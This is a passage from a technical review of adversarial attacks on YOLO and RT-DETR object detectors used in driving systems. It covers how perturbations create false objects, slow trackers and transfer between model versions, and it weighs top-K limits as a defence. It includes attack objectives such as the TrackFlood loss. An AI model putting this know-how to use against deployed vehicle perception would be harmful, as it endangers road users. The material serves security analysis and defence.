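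| Loss the attack raises | YOLOv3 to YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | $\hat C_i$ on objectness | no such loss |
| Classification | 0 | $\hat p_i^c$ on each of the 80 classes |
| Localization | 0 | 0 |

Raising YOLOv8's classification loss therefore raises the class scores on empty road and sky, much as raising the objectness loss raised the objectness scores on YOLOv4. In an image with one car and ten assigned boxes, the 8,390 background boxes contribute 671,200 terms to the classification loss. If Choi and Tian's comparison were repeated on YOLOv8, the classification loss should be the strongest target instead of one of the two weak ones, while the localization loss should stay weak. The later fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues can also be adapted to YOLOv8 by labeling every box as background and raising the classification loss.

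In one respect, false objects should be easier to create on YOLOv8, because a box needs only a high enough class score to pass the confidence threshold. On YOLOv5, a low class probability can keep a box below the threshold no matter how high its objectness is.

The attack may be weaker on these detectors for two reasons. The first is that each background box now has 80 scores, and pixel changes that raise "car" may lower "chair", so the gradients may partly cancel. An attacker can avoid this by raising only the highest class score of each box. The second is that training has pushed the class scores of background boxes towards 0, which YOLOv5's training did not do.

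The effect on real objects is harder to predict. If a box on a car has a target of 0.8, raising the loss lowers a score of 0.6 but raises a score of 0.9. The program also chooses the assigned boxes again at every PGD step, so a box that the attack has shifted away from the car can lose its assignment and become a background box. The attack then pushes its score up.

### Tests on YOLOv8

No study appears to have compared attacks on the separate losses of YOLOv8 or a later version and counted the false positives. The closest test, by Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacks the sum of the losses. They trained the smallest YOLOv8 model on images from a toy-sized robot car, which sends its camera frames to a server that runs the detector and returns driving commands. They altered the frames on the server with FGSM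 and ten-step PGD.

In the paper's example image, PGD created false positives at small budgets and hid vehicles and traffic lights at larger ones. The reported test-set precision and recall give the number of false positives per real object, which is recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Attack, at the largest budget | Precision | Recall | Implied false positives per real object |
|---|---|---|---|
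| None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Both attacks at least doubled the false positives, but neither made the detector report a very large number of boxes. Under PGD it reported fewer boxes than on clean images, about 0.7 per real object instead of 0.9. Some of the false positives were mislabeled real objects, since PGD often made the detector label stop signs and traffic lights as "vehicle".

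The result neither confirms nor refutes the derivation. The attack raised the position losses as well, which may have diverted it from the background. Al Islam and El-Wakeel also give no confidence threshold. Ultralytics' own evaluation program reports precision and recall at the threshold that balances them best, and that threshold can rise under attack and remove many weaker false objects from the count. (They describe the largest budget, 0.04 of the pixel range, as 8/255, but it is about 10/255.)

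Latency attacks give stronger evidence that class scores alone can produce false objects, because *Overload* removed most of YOLOv8's accuracy in the hardening tests. Wang and colleagues describe objectness as embedded in YOLOv8's classification output. When they hardened the model with *Underload*, they presumably raised the classification loss instead of the objectness loss, though they do not say so.

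False positives on YOLOv8 can also be an unwanted by-product. *TACO* (2024) describes a painted pattern that hides a truck from YOLOv8 by lowering class scores. An early version hid the truck, but the detector reported other objects on parts of its surface. The loss had included only boxes with a high enough IoU with the truck, which excluded small boxes inside it because their IoU is very low. The false detections disappeared when the loss selected boxes by the share of their own area that lies on the truck, which is 1 for any box inside it.

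### Do the perturbations transfer between versions?

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO models*, tested whether false-object attacks made on one YOLO version work on another, using ship detectors. They trained a larger and a smaller model each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on three ship datasets, separately and in every combination, for a total of 42 detectors. They merged all types of ship into one class, so YOLOv8's class score is effectively an objectness score.

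They then made adversarial images with each detector and tested them on all 42 detectors, 1,764 attacks in total. Every attack used the first version of TOG's fabrication attack, with ε = 8 and ten steps of size 2. They measured the share of the target detector's mAP that each attack removed, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

Images made with YOLOv5 and those made with YOLOv8 each reduced the target's mAP by an average of 10.9 per cent, while those made with the small YOLOv3 model reduced it by 8.6 per cent. A 10.9 per cent reduction would lower an mAP of 80 to about 71. With full access to the model, the same attack had reduced YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero. The averages include the 42 cases in which images were tested on the same detector used to make them. Excluding those cases would lower the averages by up to about 2 percentage points.

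Shared training data mattered more than the YOLO version. When the two detectors had no dataset in common, the choice of version made no significant difference. In that case, images from detectors trained on only one of the three datasets removed 2.2, 6.4 or 7.4 per cent of the mAP, depending on the dataset. When they did share data, images made with YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 removed 12.8 and 12.7 per cent. (Counting the pairs gives 432 attacks without shared data and 1,332 with it. Two passages of the paper have these numbers the other way round.)

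Manasut and colleagues conclude that TOG attacks transfer, but their figures show only weak transfer. They had no random-noise baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 2 to 7 per cent drop comes from noise alone. They also did not count false ship detections.

The study may not compare detectors with and without objectness. Its models came from the current Ultralytics library, which supplies YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with YOLOv8's output stage, and the paper does not state whether it used these versions or the originals. If it used these versions, none of the six models had an objectness score.

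Hiding attacks may transfer better. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images made to lower the confidence of the largest YOLOv8 model also fooled smaller YOLOv8 models, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. For fabrication attacks, the maritime figures agree better with EVADE, which found that latency attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions.

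### Detectors that need no NMS

YOLOv8 still needs NMS because it is trained to give high scores to up to ten boxes per object. YOLOv10 (2024) removed NMS by training two output branches on the same network. The one-to-many branch learns from several boxes per object, as in YOLOv8. The one-to-one branch learns to give a high score to a single box per object and low scores to its neighbours. After training, the detector uses only the one-to-one branch and keeps its highest-scoring boxes.

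Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept this design in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. They argue that YOLOv10 under-trained the one-to-one branch by giving both branches the same weight throughout training, so YOLO26 gradually shifts the weight towards that branch. They also removed distribution focal loss, which makes the network output 64 position numbers per box instead of 4. YOLO26 reaches an mAP of 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO, depending on the model's size, and takes 1.7 to 11.8 ms per image on an Nvidia T4 GPU. It keeps the one-to-many branch as an option for users who need more accuracy. Using that branch presumably brings back NMS and the exposure to latency attacks.

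RT-DETR also has no separate objectness score. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it always outputs 300 predictions per image. During training, each labelled object is matched to one prediction, and the model learns to report no object for the rest.

All three detectors do the same amount of computation for every image, so an attacker cannot slow them down with extra boxes, but an attack could still reduce their accuracy. In the one-to-one branch, every box on a car except one has a target of 0, so an attack that raises the classification loss should also raise the scores of those other boxes. YOLOv8 would remove most of these duplicates during NMS, but YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have no such step. This too is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

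### Moving the delay to the tracker

In a vehicle, the detector usually passes its boxes to a tracker, which typically does three things for each frame:

1. It predicts where each known object should be now.
2. It compares every prediction with every new detection and finds the best overall matching.
3. It updates the matched tracks, starts new ones for unmatched detections, and drops a track after it has gone unmatched for a set number of frames, often 30.

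With $T$ tracks and $D$ detections, the second step needs $T \times D$ comparisons, and finding the best matching can take time proportional to the cube of the larger of $T$ and $D$. False objects raise $D$ immediately, and they raise $T$ in later frames because the tracker keeps searching for them after they disappear.

*SlowTrack* (2023) introduced an attack on the tracking stage, aimed at systems whose detectors still used NMS. Wang and colleagues report that it raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95 per cent. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a physical version, tested on video from a moving camera that imitated the attacked car's view. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. The tracker caused 99 per cent of the delay and NMS caused 1 per cent, or about 25 ms.

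Removing NMS does little to protect the whole system if the tracker causes most of the delay. In September 2026, *TrackFlood* tested this on YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR.

The attack needs full access to the model. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of box $i$, which in these detectors is a class score, and let $\tau = 0.25$ be the confidence threshold. The attack replaces the count of detections, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth version:

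$$w_i = \sigma\big(50\,(c_i - \tau)\big)\, m_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flood}} = \sum_i w_i .$$

The mask $m_i$ is 0 for boxes in the padding around the photograph and 1 elsewhere. A box with confidence 0.05 counts as almost 0, one with 0.24 as 0.38, one with 0.26 as 0.62 and one with 0.90 as 1. A second term rewards boxes that lie far apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = \text{Var}_w(b_x) + \text{Var}_w(b_y),$$

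where $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the coordinates of the box centres and the variance gives each box the weight $w_i$. Four false objects at almost the same spot might become a single track, while four in different places need four tracks. PGD raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flood}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}$ in 40 steps.

The formulas suggest that the spread term has very little effect. The coordinates run from 0 to 1, so each variance is at most 0.25 and the term adds at most 0.05, whereas one more detection adds about 1. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the attack without the spread term.

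The flood term is also weak on boxes far below the threshold, where its gradient is very small. Multiplying out the slopes gives a gradient about 20,000 times as large for a box with confidence 0.24 as for one with 0.05. The attack therefore mostly creates detections from boxes that were already close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues got the most boxes past YOLOv5's filter with a function that pushes low-scoring boxes hard, so a different objective might flood these detectors more effectively.

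RT-DETR resisted the plain count. For that model, the attack instead pushes each of the 300 predictions until its confidence reaches 0.55.

### How much it slowed the system down

In the paper's best-known example, a single frame of a KITTI driving video attacked at ε = 8, YOLO26 reported 40 objects instead of 7 and took no longer to process the frame. The increase was usually smaller. The researchers trained one universal pattern per detector and applied it to 593 new frames. Average detections per frame rose from 6.0 to 9.1 on YOLO26, from 5.9 to 14.2 on YOLOv10 and from 22.8 to 65.4 on RT-DETR. In a small test on six frames, random noise at the same budget left the count unchanged.

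They timed everything on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The detector's own time stayed within 1 per cent of normal at every budget. The table shows how many times longer the detector and tracker took together, using ByteTrack, a common tracker, and universal patterns different from the ones that produced the counts above.

| Detector | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | Frames over 33 ms at ε = 32 |
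|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 2.59 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLO26 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 26% |

At ε = 8 the attack slowed the system by 9 to 47 per cent, but every frame met the 33 ms deadline of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Even with YOLOv10, 99 per cent of frames took 10 ms or less. Delays were severe only at ε = 32, where each pixel value may change by an eighth of its range. At that setting YOLOv10 reported 238 objects per frame. With OC-SORT, a tracker that spends more time on matching, the system took 13.5 times as long and every frame missed the deadline.

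YOLO26 stopped getting slower after ε = 16 because the number of false objects levelled off at 88 to 98 per frame. RT-DETR looks the least affected in the table partly because it is a slow detector, so the tracker's extra time is a smaller share of the total. In the test on 593 frames, its tracker alone took 2.2 times as long under attack, a larger increase than with either YOLO model.

The exact multiples are uncertain. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack at ε = 8, the paper reports 1.05, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.22 in different experiments, which used different patterns or frames. The timing also assumes that the detector and tracker run one after the other. If they run in parallel, a slower tracker doesn't lower the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector, after which the frame rate depends only on the tracker.

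A driving system might also remove many of the false detections by discarding irrelevant classes before tracking. In the example frame, chairs, umbrellas and a dining table made up many of the 40 objects. The researchers did not test an attack limited to vehicles and pedestrians, which would get past such a filter.

### Limiting what reaches the tracker

The paper also tests a defence that passes only the $K$ highest-confidence detections to the tracker. Unlike `max_det` in a detector with NMS, this limit comes before the compute-heavy stage, so it caps the work in each frame. A second version divides the image into regions and allows at most three detections in each. The table shows the results at ε = 8. The share kept is the fraction of detections on clean frames that the limit lets through.

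| Limit | RT-DETR: share kept | RT-DETR: slowdown | YOLO26: share kept | YOLO26: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.08 | 100% | 1.17 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 70% | 1.06 | not tested | not tested |
| 15 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01 | 95% | 1.10 |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 67% | 1.03 |
| 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 | 88% | 1.09 |

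At this budget the limit does more harm than good. On RT-DETR, it removes an 8 per cent slowdown but loses 58 per cent of the detections on unattacked frames. On YOLO26, a limit of 5 removes most of a 17 per cent slowdown but loses a third of the detections. The attack caused no missed deadlines on either detector. A limit makes more sense against the attack at ε = 32, but the researchers did not test it there.

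The limit may do more harm under attack than the table suggests. As with a lower `max_nms`, an attacker who knows the limit could crowd out real objects with higher-scoring false ones. The researchers acknowledge this but did not test such an attack. They also counted detections without checking them against the labelled objects, so the figures do not show how many real cars or pedestrians the limit removes.

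The limit does not fully bound the tracker's work over time either. If the detector passes on 10 detections per frame and tracks survive for 30 frames, a sustained attack can still build up about 300 tracks.
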